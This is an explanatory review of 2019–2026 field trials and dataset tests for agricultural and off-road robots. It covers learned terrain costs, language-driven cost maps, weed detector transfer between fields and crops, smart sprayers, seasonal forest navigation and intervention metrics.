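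On the longer courses, the researchers counted interventions. The learned costs reduced them from 7 to 3 on a 400 m course, from 9 to 6 on a 3,150 m course, and from 11 to 7 on a 950 m course. The abstract's "up to 57%" comes from the 400 m course, and the reduction across all three was 41%. The study doesn't report how many runs were made on these courses, and the counts are small. If two systems were equally likely to need help, ten interventions would split 7–3 or more unevenly by chance about a third of the time. A combined split at least as uneven as 27–16 would occur about one time in eight.

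A smooth ride is a fair proxy reward for good driving on a trail, but in a field it leaves out most of what the farmer cares about. Seedlings in finely tilled soil barely shake a heavy vehicle, so a robot that minimizes shaking could drive along a row of them. Soil compaction, in which a machine's weight squeezes out the air spaces that roots and water need, harms later harvests, and soft, damp soil that compacts easily may well give a gentle ride.

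Tall grass poses the opposite problem, because it is harmless but can look rough in laser data. A ride-based cost should help, since grass over smooth ground gives a smooth ride. But the network could learn only from ground the vehicle had driven over, so it could not learn how to rate a boulder. The researchers therefore also kept a height limit, set at 0.5 m on the long courses, which blocks tall grass as well as boulders. On the 950 m course, about half of which was covered in tall vegetation, the learned system still needed help seven times.

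A more recent system, *DGT-Map* (2026), makes the cost depend on the direction of travel and the type of vehicle as well as the location. This is an improvement because a bank that is easy to drive along may be hard to climb. But the cost still measures disturbance to the vehicle, not damage to the ground.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Few farmers will want to tune weights or record hours of driving, but most could say "keep off the wet corner." *OVERSEEC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) turns sentences like this into a cost map over a satellite image. A language model lists the types of ground that matter and ranks them. Vision models find each type in the image, and the language model then writes a short program that calculates the cost of each pixel. In one test, the user preferred roads and trails, accepted grass and wanted to avoid a baseball field, so the program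 had to treat the field's grass differently from other grass. Ground that matches nothing on the list gets the highest cost, which is a sensible default. Users can reword the request and have a new map within minutes.

Rana and colleagues judged the maps by the routes a planner drew on them. Viswanath and colleagues compared the same system with recorded human driving, using a prompt that favored roads and trails, put grassland next and ruled out quarries, water and dense vegetation. The map's average penalty for the ground on the planned routes was only 23% of its average penalty for the ground people had driven on. The planner was taking shortcuts through terrain the drivers avoided. Either the drivers were wasting effort or they knew something the prompt left out. A different prompt might have done better, and Viswanath and colleagues were testing a rival to the system when they wrote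 this one, but a farmer's first attempt would probably have gaps too.

One remedy is to treat language as a starting point. In *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026) begin with about 300 general rules, written by a language model, about which ground is easier to cross. People then correct the system by comparing pairs of spots in photographs. The researchers argue that some local correction is unavoidable because no single label can be right for every robot or task. Comparisons are quick to make, but the researchers note that they show only which spot is easier, not by how much. In the grass example, the size of that difference decided the route. The measured results come from recorded images, so it is not yet clear how well a robot would drive using this system.

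Instructions about terrain also don't cover every obstacle on it. *RECAST* (2026) builds a cost map from requests such as staying far from a construction fence and stepping onto gravel if necessary. A version that used terrain costs alone succeeded in 58.8% of tests and collided in 35.3%. The full system adds a separate map of collision risk and can veto paths. If it rejects every candidate path, the robot stops, whatever the instruction was.

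### What the 2026 trials added

The 2026 trials did not use longer courses than the 2019 and 2022 studies, but their best systems went farther between interventions, though on different ground. Viswanath and colleagues trained their map on satellite images, aerial lidar and 1,130 km of driving routes that people had uploaded to a public mapping project. They tested it on a Warthog, a wheeled research robot, at two sites in Texas that were not in the training data. Across four routes, the robot needed 2 interventions with the map and 14 without it. If the robot were equally reliable with and without the map, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in 240.

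This result is much stronger than the 2022 one, but the comparison robot had no long-range map, so the trial measures the value of an overhead view as much as the value of learned costs. On one route, the comparison robot climbed a levee and came dangerously close to the water because its sensors could not see the flat ground beyond. With the map, the robot needed six interventions on three further routes, the longest nearly 2 km. The researchers did not run the comparison on those routes because they considered it too dangerous near hazards such as quarry edges.

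The human driving also contributed little by itself. When the researchers trained the map on driven routes alone, it hardly distinguished busy routes from rarely used alternatives, with a gap of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding known trails and hand-chosen rules about slope, height and surface widened the gap to 0.200. A driven route is good evidence that the ground under it is passable, but it provides little information about the ground on either side.

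In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) used four hours of driving from all four seasons for training, then tested four systems on a snowy 1.4 km course. Three of the systems had also learned to fill in parts of the map that the sensors had not yet seen.

| System | Interventions | Of these, for a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, gaps left unfilled | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
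| Hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned costs | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned costs with adjustable caution | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

The hand-designed formula, with coefficients adjusted to match human driving, needed no more interventions than the best learned system and was faster. The abstract's figure of "80% fewer navigation errors" compares the cautious system with the weakest of the four and seems to count collisions twice. Still, one intervention at 4.5 m/s or more is progress over the 2023 trial, in which the vehicle averaged about 3.2 m/s, even allowing for the different course.

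The most useful result came from a test with traffic cones, which were absent from the training drives. With ordinary learned costs, the planner drove straight through them. The cautious system gave more weight to its worst predictions and went around them, into the grass. It becomes more cautious as the vehicle speeds up and less cautious as it slows down, so that the vehicle doesn't get stuck. This rule makes sense on a trail, but on a farm it could make a robot that has slowed down for something unfamiliar gradually more likely to drive over it.

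### Models that turn images and instructions into movement

A vision-language-action model can work without a cost map. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers adapt a model trained on images and text from the web to output robot movements. The robot supplies camera images and an instruction, and the model returns commands for the wheels or the arm. Most of these models learn by copying demonstrations, so they too inherit the demonstrator's preferences. Zhu and colleagues could see from their cost map that the penalty for pits was too low, but an engineer with no map to inspect may discover such an error only when the robot drives into a pit.

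Kadam and Parsa reviewed 89 works and report that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. This is a serious weakness for farm use because fields change all the time. *CATNAV* (2026) cites navigation models of this kind, including NaVILA for legged robots and VAMOS, but there is much less evidence from farms. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the agricultural evidence "relatively limited" and treat farming as a stress case for outdoor robustness, not as a mature use. The farm examples they mention identify growth stages or support treatment decisions rather than drive a machine. Most of the safety benchmarks Li and Yin's team reviewed run in simulation, while outdoor robots face glare, rain, dust, mud and long hours with few people watching.

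*AgriVLN* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,560 episodes in six types of farm scene, along with a system that breaks an instruction into subtasks and carries them out in order. The benchmark gives researchers their first common test for farm robots that follow instructions. *AgriSense* (2026) tests a model in a virtual greenhouse, where it chooses climate settings, picks a zone and decides whether to spray. The test of the spraying decision used 43 samples, and the paper notes that this does not establish performance in the field. Even a perfect score on 43 samples would be compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

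Fruit picking is further along than driving. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists a strawberry-harvesting study, HarvestFlex, that adapts such a model to real conditions. The trial of a two-armed apple picker in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) gives a sense of how much testing a farmer might want. The robot made 1,738 picking attempts in Washington State in October 2025 and succeeded in 80.0%, with an operator lining it up at each tree. The models that interpret the images may also need work. *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report* (2026) repeats an earlier judgment that current vision-language models are not ready for agriculture.

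### What a watched trial can show

A short trial with a researcher ready to take over is a good way to find gaps in a specification. A single run was enough to expose the gaps involving the cones and the levee. Such a trial can also compare two specifications fairly if nothing else changes. In the 2023 trial, the team swapped the cost maps and kept the vehicle and all its other software the same.

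The failures that such a trial misses depend largely on its rule for intervening. On the long courses in 2022, the safety driver was to intervene only if the vehicle missed a waypoint by more than 4 m or was about to hit something it couldn't drive over. Under that rule, a robot could crush 100 m of lettuce without an intervention, and the run would still count as perfect. The intervention rule is also a specification, and it can have the same omissions as the cost map it is meant to test.

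The researchers also choose the course. Guaman Castro and colleagues laid out short courses where the straight path was rough and a smoother detour was available. This is a reasonable way to check whether the costs work, but not to estimate how often a farm would need them. A few hours of driving also can't reveal harm that builds up with repeated passes, such as soil compaction, or failures that appear only when the season changes.

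Having a person on hand also makes failures look less serious. In the 2023 trial, the safety driver steered the vehicle past each trouble spot and handed control back, so getting stuck counted as one intervention and the run went on. If a driverless tractor got stuck while the farmer was asleep, it could lose the rest of the night's work.

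## Dataset tests: weed detectors moved to new fields and crops

Researchers need only labeled photographs of a field to test a weed detector on it, so they can test one detector in many places without moving a machine. Several groups published such tests in 2026. Detectors usually did much worse on unfamiliar fields, but the drop varied widely and was hard to predict from a detector's accuracy on the field it was trained on.

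### What changes from field to field

The most obvious change is in appearance. In *Targeted weed management of Palmer amaranth using robotics and deep learning (YOLOv7)*, a spraying robot passed over outdoor tubs of corn and Palmer amaranth, a pigweed. The light was much brighter than in the training images, so the researchers lowered the confidence threshold for spraying to 25%. In the best of three runs, the robot still hit only 24 of 37 weeds and sprayed 13 bare spots.

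The share of weeds can also change, even if weeds and crops look the same as before. Suppose half the plants in the training images are weeds, and the detector's probabilities are right for that mixture. In a field where one plant in ten is a weed, a plant scored at 0.5 has only a 0.1 probability of being a weed, because the starting odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9. A farmer who set a spraying threshold from the costs of spraying a crop plant and of missing a weed would be comparing it with scores that are too high.

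Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, tested a spraying system on images from ten European farms that were new to it. On the farm with the fewest weeds, where 12% of the images contained a weed, 64% of the sprays would have hit no weed. On the weediest farm, where 46% of the images contained a weed, 29% of the sprays would have hit none. This share was lower only because there were more weeds to hit. The system was more likely to spray clean ground on the weediest farm, where it would have sprayed about 31% of the weed-free patches, compared with 21% on the farm with the fewest weeds.

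What counts as a weed can change too. Kernels left over from last year's corn harvest sprout among this year's soybeans. These plants, called volunteers, can cut soybean yields by 10 to 50%, according to University of Minnesota Extension's *When corn becomes a weed*. Nebraska Extension reports that 3,500 volunteer corn plants per acre reduce yields by 10% in soybean but only 2% in corn. Kansas State University's *Plan now for volunteer corn control* acknowledges that people can debate whether volunteer corn is truly a weed.

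A robot may therefore have to protect corn one summer and kill it the next, although corn looks the same in both years. Somebody has to tell the robot what this year's crop is, because more photographs won't help with this. The law can also affect which plants the robot has to kill. Segreto, Negri and colleagues (2025), in *A Leaf-Level Dataset for Soybean-Cotton Detection and Segmentation*, note that some regions require farmers to destroy volunteer plants so that pests such as the cotton boll weevil can't live on them.

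One solution is to label plants by species instead of as crop or weed. Segreto and colleagues labeled 12,411 leaves as either soybean or cotton, so a farmer could use the same detector every year and change only the instruction about which species to keep. This wouldn't help with volunteer corn in a cornfield, where the crop and the weed are the same species. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026) describes a model that searches for a named plant using a botanical description. In one example, the model's output lists a visible leaf stalk as confirmation that it has found volunteer corn, but corn leaves have no stalk.

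### How researchers score a detector

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that contain a weed, and recall is the share of the weeds that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision combines the two across all thresholds, and mean average precision is its mean over the plant classes.

Suppose a photograph contains four weeds and the detector draws five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first, second and fourth boxes are right and the other two are wrong, so the detector misses one weed. The first two weeds each count as 1 because the detector had made no mistakes when it found them. The third counts as 0.75 because three of the first four boxes were right, and the missed weed counts as 0. The average precision is the mean of these four values, 0.69.

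A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps a human-drawn box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The lenient version of the score requires an overlap of at least 0.5, which two boxes of equal size just reach when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The strict version averages the scores at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The lenient version is probably closer to what matters for a nozzle that wets a patch much wider than the weed, while a hoe or a laser needs a more exact position.

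Neither version scores the threshold that the sprayer actually uses, so a detector can earn a high score and still spray badly.

### Seven datasets

Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, trained the same type of detector separately on each of seven public datasets, with images from places such as cornfields, cotton fields, gardens and greenhouses. They merged all weed species into one class, tested each detector on all seven datasets, and counted any box on a crop plant as an error. On the strict score, the detectors averaged 0.603 on their own datasets and 0.148 on the others, a fall of about 76%.

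Some pairs scored well above that average. A detector trained on five weed species scored 0.562 on images of Palmer amaranth, and one trained on 12 cotton weeds scored 0.551 on the same images. Both training sets include Palmer amaranth, which probably explains much of the improvement.

Zdraveska and colleagues also trained one detector on all seven datasets together, and it averaged 0.62. One detector can evidently handle all seven datasets when it has trained on images from each, but the experiment doesn't show that training on varied data helps it handle a new dataset.

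Much of the 76% fall probably comes from differences in photography and labeling. The cornfield images, taken from farm machinery, contain about 79 labeled plants each. The cotton images, taken with handheld phones and cameras, contain fewer than two each. The teams that made the datasets also followed different rules about what to draw a box around. A farmer who moves a sprayer to the next field keeps the same cameras, so the drop should be smaller.

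A study of cowpeas gives a better idea of how much smaller the fall can be. In *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod Detection*, Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026) used the same rover and cameras at two California sites, Davis and Kearney, over two years to detect flowers and pods rather than weeds. On the lenient score, out of 100, their flower detector scored 76.3 in familiar conditions, about 65 in a new year, and 51.7 or 67.3 at a new site, depending on which site was new. The pod detector's score fell from 65.1 to about 50 in each case. New plant varieties alone lowered the scores by less than 2 points. The falls for a new year or site range from 12% to 32%, far less than 76% but still large enough to matter to a farmer.

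### From cotton to soybean and back

*On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about moving detectors between crops. It used drone images of cotton and soybean fields in the same part of the American South, all taken from 25 feet, and two public datasets with other kinds of images. On the lenient score, a detector trained on cotton scored 57.8 in soybean, compared with 76.8 for one trained on soybean. The soybean detector scored 7.5 in cotton, compared with 37.4 for one trained on cotton.

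Choosing the detector that was more accurate on its own fields would have meant moving the wrong one. The soybean detector was twice as accurate on soybean as the cotton detector was on cotton, but it was almost useless on cotton. The cotton detector scored higher in soybean than in cotton.

The cotton images are harder, but that explains only part of the asymmetry. The cotton detector scored 75% as high in soybean as a detector trained there, while the soybean detector scored only 20% as high in cotton as one trained there. The study doesn't isolate the cause, but the cotton dataset is larger, with 5,706 image tiles compared with 1,628, and the soybean labels cover only pigweed. If the cotton field contained a wider range of weeds, its detector would have been better prepared for soybean than the soybean detector was for cotton.

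A detector can also transfer better in one direction than the other when the cameras are identical. Kamangir and colleagues' flower detector did better when trained on Kearney images and tested on Davis images than the other way around, but their pod detector did slightly better when trained on Davis images and tested on Kearney images. A company therefore can't assume that one site is the best place to collect training images for every task.

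Prabhakar and colleagues then tried unsupervised adaptation, which uses images from the new field without labels. One method, self-distillation, uses a slowly updated copy of the detector to label the new images, and the detector learns from those labels. Another, adversarial alignment, trains the detector to represent both fields so similarly that a second network can't distinguish them. When the detector was moved from cotton to soybean, self-distillation lowered the score from 57.8 to 50.3 and alignment lowered it to 42.8. One plausible reason is that self-distillation can reinforce the copy's mistakes, while alignment can erase differences that the detector needs.

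These methods sometimes help. Self-distillation raised the soybean detector's score on ground-level photographs of cotton weeds from 18.8 to 36.9. The researchers used the adaptation software's default settings, and careful tuning might have improved the results. In *From Web Data to Real Fields* (Tzouras, Nalpantidis and Güldenring, 2024), a method designed for farm robots improved plant detection by 7.5% when it was used to adapt a detector from internet images to a robot's own fields. But a farmer without labelled images can't tell whether adaptation has helped or hurt.

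### What a few local labels can do

Labels gave much better results in soybean, but not in cotton:

| Training data → new field | No local labels | 5 labeled tiles | 25 labeled tiles | All local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| Ground-level cotton weeds → soybean | 6.0 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 84.9 |
| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 35.1 |
| Ground-level cotton weeds → cotton | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 43.2 |

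With 25 labeled tiles, the cotton detector slightly beat the detector trained only on soybean, which scored 76.8. Each tile is a 640-pixel square cut from a drone photograph, so this large gain required labeling only about half the area of one full photograph. In the cotton field, the same amount of labeling raised the soybean detector's score by about 2 points, to a quarter of what local training achieved.

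Under sparse supervision, then, a person who labels a few images at the start of a job may give a robot nearly all the local knowledge it needs, or almost none. The supervisor needs a separate set of labels to find out which. Prabhakar and colleagues used additional labeled images from the new field to choose the best version of each detector, so they used more than 25 labeled tiles in total.

A small sample can be enough to check a detector. If a supervisor picks 100 weeds at random and the detector finds 90, its true detection rate in that field is probably between 83% and 94%. The supervisor would very likely notice a detector as poor as the one in the cotton field well before checking all 100.

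Computer-generated images can reduce the number of labeled real images a detector needs. Kamangir and colleagues trained a detector on 1,000 artificial cowpea images, adjusted to resemble real camera output, plus a few real ones from Kearney. With five real images, it scored 51.8 for flowers there, the same as a detector trained on real images from Davis but far below the 76.3 reached in familiar conditions. For pods in a new year, the best version scored only 35.2 even with ten real images, compared with 50.2 for a detector trained on real images from the other year.

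### Warning the supervisor

A supervisor could check less often if the machine detected unfamiliar conditions and signaled for help. Melki and colleagues came close to this with conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to set how much doubt to allow. In the simplest version, the software runs the detector on weed images it wasn't trained on and finds a probability that 90% of them reach. If that probability is 0.2, the sprayer treats every patch where the detector gives at least a 0.2 probability of a weed.

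As long as new images come from the same population as those examples, the sprayer will hit at least 90% of weeds on average, however poor the detector is. With a worse detector, it will spray more clean ground. In a test on familiar farms, where 29% of the patches contained weeds, the system sprayed 40% of the patches and hit 90% of the weeds. Without conformal prediction, the same detector recognized 82% of the weeds.

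The guarantee doesn't hold on a new farm, because the images may come from a different population. Average coverage across the ten new farms was about 90%, but three farms fell below the target, at 88%, 85% and 78%. On the worst farm, the system missed more than twice as many weeds as the target allowed.

For each image, the software lists every answer it can't rule out, such as "weed" or "corn," and the list tends to get longer when the detector is unsure. Melki and colleagues suggest using longer lists as a warning sign. They didn't test an alarm, but their results allow a rough trial. On images of weeds, the list contained a single answer 79% of the time on average. An alarm set to go off when that share fell below 72% would have flagged the farms with 78% and 85% coverage and missed the one with 88%.

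It would also have flagged one of the seven farms that met the target. That alarm would still have been useful, because the system sprayed 69% of the patches there when only 24% contained weeds. However, this threshold was chosen in hindsight, using just ten farms. The percentages also come from images that people had already labeled as weeds, and a working sprayer wouldn't have those labels.

Comparing new images with the training images requires no labels. Kamangir and colleagues measured differences in brightness, sharpness and other features, and found almost no shift for new plant varieties but a clear shift for new years and sites. The size of the shift was a less reliable guide to how much accuracy fell. For flowers, the measured shift was larger from Kearney to Davis than from Davis to Kearney, but accuracy fell by 9 points from Kearney to Davis and by almost 25 in the other direction.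 An alarm based on these measurements could alert a supervisor that conditions have changed, but the supervisor would need other evidence to judge whether the change is serious.

Local labels can correct the sprayer's threshold even when they can't improve its detector. Suppose a supervisor labels nine randomly chosen weeds in a new field and sets the threshold just low enough for the sprayer to hit all nine. The next randomly chosen weed then has at least a 90% chance of being hit, because each of the ten weeds is equally likely to be the hardest to recognize. But with only nine labels, the threshold would catch fewer than 80% of the field's weeds about 13% of the time. With 99 labeled weeds and a threshold that catches 90 of them, this would almost never happen. If the detector is very poor, the sprayer would have to spray most of the field to catch this many weeds.

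### Commercial sprayers in real fields

None of these dataset tests measured crop loss or how much herbicide a machine used. Melki and colleagues estimated the sprayed area from photographs, assuming that each image lined up with one nozzle and that no spray drifted.

Commercial sprayers have performed better in field trials than the dataset tests might suggest. Leise, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested sprayers from Greeneye Technology and John Deere in Nebraska and found that they controlled weeds about as well as spraying the whole field, with savings that depended on how weedy the field was. WSSA's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) reports that another sprayer lowered herbicide costs in Kansas and Illinois with no loss of weed control. Robotics and Automation News reports that in trials Deere commissioned in seven states, soybean fields yielded an average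 of 2 bushels per acre more with See & Spray than with conventional spraying.

These trials compare ways of spraying, not familiar fields with unfamiliar ones, so they don't contradict the dataset tests. In the three-year Arkansas soybean trial, which Deere partly funded, every plot also received a blanket treatment at planting, which helped the sprayers by stopping many weeds from emerging. Ordinary farms may see smaller benefits. Soybean Research & Information Network's *Targeted Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns* reports that targeted spraying saved less herbicide in working fields in Pennsylvania than in the strips set aside for trials, though the sprayers typically ran at medium sensitivity and wet or otherwise difficult weather made it hard to spray on time.

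A low sensitivity setting can make a sprayer miss many more weeds, even in the same field. Avent and colleagues cite their earlier results from 11 trials in corn, cotton and soybean, on pigweeds about 2 cm tall growing between the rows. Conventional spraying had a more than 99% chance of treating such a weed, compared with only about 55% for See & Spray at its lowest sensitivity. Lovett (2025) reports in *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology* that Jason Norsworthy, who led the Arkansas research, recommends high sensitivity in most situations.

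A farmer might not discover this from the harvest. Over the three years in Arkansas, weeds were building up in the plots sprayed at the lowest sensitivity, yet those plots yielded 4,480 kg of soybeans per hectare, compared with 4,220 kg for plots sprayed all over, perhaps because less herbicide landed on the crop.

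## Long field trials: robots through changing seasons

Snow, leaves and mud change the ground a robot has to cross, so researchers need about a year to test whether its navigation keeps working. In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) describe a year-long trial in a northern conifer forest in Quebec. They collected 64 km of recordings and compared nine navigation methods.

*FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset recorded in Quebec with a Warthog, the half-tonne robot model that Viswanath and colleagues tested in Texas. Tracks replaced its wheels for the snowiest months. The robot drove six routes, from 300 m to 2.2 km long, at least nine times each. Temperatures ranged from −34 °C to 25 °C. Snow lay more than a meter deep in the open, and the banks beside plowed roads reached 3 m. Farms do not yet have a comparable record. The paper lists two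 multi-season datasets from plantations, which cover only 3 km and 6 km.

People drove the robot on most of the runs, and the researchers ran the nine methods on the recordings afterward. The trial therefore measures whether the methods could locate the robot, which is only part of driving well. A robot that steers by a wrong position estimate can leave the road, but wrong estimates in this trial usually had no such effect.

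### Nine methods and a simple baseline

All nine methods estimate the robot's position without satellite signals, which trees often block. The simplest counts wheel turns and tracks the robot's heading with motion sensors. On average it was off by 3.6% of the distance travelled, or 3.6 m after 100 m. That is nearly five rows of corn at a common spacing of 0.75 m, so a farm robot couldn't rely on this method alone. Even so, most of the other methods were no more accurate.

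Those eight methods use a camera, a lidar or a radar, which measures distances with radio waves. On average, their errors were about 10 percentage points higher than the baseline's. These are some of the results:

| Method | Sensor | Error in earlier tests | Error in the Quebec forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Wheels and motion sensors | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| KISS-ICP | Lidar | 0.6% | under 1% |
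| 2Fast-2Lamaa | Lidar | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| cuVSLAM | Camera | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| ORORA | Radar | 4.1% | 13% |

The comparison is rough because the earlier tests involved other vehicles, other places and slightly different measures of error. Boxan and colleagues conclude that complex methods gained little accuracy over the baseline and were much more fragile. This overstates the accuracy of the cameras and radars, most of which did worse than counting wheel turns, and slightly understates that of lidar, which cut the error by more than half.

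Some of the complexity made performance worse. Many methods try to correct accumulated error by recognizing places the robot has already visited. But forest roads look alike, especially to a coarse sensor. One radar system matched its location to an earlier one 9,860 times over 48 runs. Nearly all of these matches were false, and the system's average error rose by 44 percentage points.

The researchers counted a run as a failure if the method stopped producing positions before 95% of the recording had played. One radar method failed in 17% of its runs, mostly at one creek crossing, and one camera method failed at night. Under this rule, a run does not count as a failure even if the method gives the wrong position from start to finish. That could be worse than a crash when supervision is sparse, because software that detects it is lost can at least stop the robot and send for help.

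### How snow changes the scene and the robot

Camera methods track distinctive points from one image to the next. Points on nearby ground are the most useful for measuring how far the robot has moved, but smooth snow has very few. One method detected 56% of its points in the lower half of the image in summer and only 1.8% in winter. A second, rear-facing camera lost far fewer points because the robot's tracks were in view. Plowed roads also helped.

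Lidar performed best. One lidar method's typical error in measuring distance stayed below 0.6% in summer, autumn and winter, probably because its 128 beams reached the treetops, which change much less than the ground.

Snow also changes the robot's own position. On a meter of snow, the robot drives up to a meter higher, and it tips as it climbs over a snowbank. These changes matter most for the radar, which scans in a single flat plane. The lidar on this robot sat about 1.1 m above the ground. A flat scan from that height, tipped by 10°, would hit level ground only about 6 m away on one side and point at the sky on the other, so neither half would match a map made on level ground.

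The researchers tested five of the methods by giving each a map from one date and recordings from another. This was a worst case, because the methods weren't allowed to update their maps from one season to the next. 2Fast-2Lamaa did well in almost every combination. The other lidar method finished most of its runs, but its error reached 44.5% when it placed winter recordings on a summer map. The radar method usually lost its position at the start if either the map or the recording came from winter. Neither camera method could follow a route on a map from a different date, even within the same season.

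One of those camera methods, ORB-SLAM3, looks much better in the dataset paper. Boxan and colleagues found that, with a January map, it had the lowest error of four methods in four of nine deployments, including an error of 0.9% in October. This is probably because they scored its whole path, including any stretches where it had lost its place on the map and was estimating its movement from scratch. They leave open how much the old map contributed. The same software can therefore look excellent or useless on much the same recordings, depending on whether losing the map counts as a failure.

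The robot also got partly stuck in snow 62 times, mostly on hills during one January deployment, and the driver had to rock it back and forth to free it. Snow depth alone predicted this risk poorly. The robot crossed 40 cm of fresh snow easily in November, but its wheels spun in a similar depth of wet snow in April. Spinning also causes errors in the baseline, which counts every turn of the wheels as movement. The baseline's error on one route reached 15.3% in late January, compared with 5% or less in every other deployment tested.

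### Retracing a taught route

In teach and repeat, a person drives a route once and the robot retraces it. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) describes a camera-based version. During teaching, the robot stores a series of local maps, each with an image and its distinctive points. When repeating the route, it uses the distance traveled from the start to select a local map. It then matches the stored points to its current image, works out how far it has strayed, and steers back.

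Specifying a route by driving it is attractive because nobody has to set costs or explain why the route is good. But the drive shows only that the ground was passable that day. Boxan and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a robot got stuck in a mud pit that had been frozen solid in winter.

In *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly a taught route goes out of date. In March 2025, they had the Warthog repeat a 570 m route in the Quebec forest using three earlier drives, recorded in November before the snow, in late January, and a few days before the test. They tried each drive with lidar and with radar. The robot completed only one of the six repeats without help, using radar and the most recent drive.

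With the January route, the radar version drove 558 m by itself but needed help at a gate where drifts had made the old path too difficult. The November route included a turn on the spot that the robot had made on wheels and bare ground but couldn't make on tracks in deep snow. A person moved it past the turn, but it couldn't work out its position again and the team canceled the run. The paper gives this run an autonomy rate of 84.1%, yet it also lists 218 m of autonomous driving on a 577 m path, which is 38%. The higher figure presumably leaves out the part of the route that the robot never reached.

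Tilt caused trouble even on recent routes. At one snowbank, the tilted radar scan made the robot's software place it too far to the right, and the robot drove off the path trying to correct its position. Lidar had a different problem with the November route, because the 3 m snowbanks matched nothing on the map. The researchers solved this by discarding every lidar point less than 1.5 m above the sensor, so that the robot navigated by trees and other tall objects. They warn that this may not work on tundra, and the same presumably applies to open fields.

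The robot's battery ran out, which corrupted the lidar records, and the satellite data are missing for the one complete success. The team had also flattened the unplowed trail with a snowmobile, so untouched snow would probably have been harder to cross.

On the January route, the robot's software estimated its typical distance from the taught path at 0.15 m, but the satellite receivers measured it at 0.77 m. Boxan and colleagues suspect that a shift in the satellite readings explains some of the difference. Even so, a remote supervisor who saw only the robot's estimate would not have known that the robot might be farther off the path.

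Newer systems deal better with changes in the scene. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), a robot learns a route with lidar and repeats it with a radar that also measures height. The robot stayed within centimeters of the taught path on average over several kilometers, and drove through smoke that was absent during teaching. Another approach updates the stored maps on each repeat, so that the robot compares today's scene with last week's instead of last season's. Both approaches help a robot find the old route, but it still needs a way to judge the ground and avoid new obstacles, such as a snowdrift blocking a gate.

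### Corn late in the season

Crops change a robot's surroundings within a single summer. *LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) tested three navigation systems on a small robot that drives under the leaves between rows of corn. The corn was in flower, and its lower leaves often blocked the sensors. Two of the systems already existed, one using a camera and the other lidar. The third was a new camera system that had learned to drive in a simulator where colored cylinders represented the plants.

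Each system made 12 runs along a 74.6 m row. After every collision, a person put the robot back in the middle of the row so that it could continue. The new system averaged 5.1 collisions per run, the older camera system 5.3 and the lidar system 6.5. No system went farther than 38.9 m without a collision. A hectare of corn at this spacing has about 13 km of rows, so even at the lowest collision rate, a person would have to reset the robot about 900 times to cover the hectare.

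All three systems generally did worse than in their original reports, much as weed detectors do in new fields. Tommaselli and colleagues attribute this to the rough ground and dense leaves, and note that earlier tests typically took place in flatter, more uniform fields. Poor settings are unlikely to be the main reason, because the team had tuned the two older systems to the site.

A separate test used a row with an 8.7 m gap in the plants on one side. The new system got through without a collision in 14 of 15 runs, the lidar system in 8 and the older camera system in 1. Over whole rows, however, the two camera systems had almost the same collision rate. Most of the new system's collisions seem to have come from uneven ground, fallen stalks, bad starting positions and the limits of its steering. In 12 more runs after the harvest, when only stalks and bare soil remained, it averaged 4.8 collisions,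 which is not a significant change, so the look of the field seems to have mattered less to this system than the ground.

### Counting interventions

Each reset in the corn was an intervention. Researchers often summarize a trial by the mean distance or time between interventions, as Mattamala and colleagues did for their legged robot's 16 forest missions. They cut each mission at every intervention and averaged the pieces in which the robot was in control:

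mean distance between interventions = total autonomous distance ÷ (number of interventions + 1)

The robot was autonomous for over 80% of the distance and over 90% of the time. The average distance between interventions ranged from 16 m to 234 m across missions, and the average time from 45 seconds to nearly eight minutes. In total, the robot covered 4.1 km in about 2.8 hours with 67 interventions, or one every two and a half minutes. The robot was still autonomous for most of the time because most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds, but a person who had to respond that often could do little else.

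The mean also hides where the trouble is. Suppose two robots each drive 1,000 m with nine interventions, and ignore the length of the interventions themselves. The first needs help every 100 m. The second drives 910 m without trouble, reaches a boggy corner, and then needs help every 10 m. Both have a mean of 100 m between interventions:

- First robot: 10 pieces of 100 m, or 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 m
- Second robot: one piece of 910 m and nine of 10 m, or 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 m

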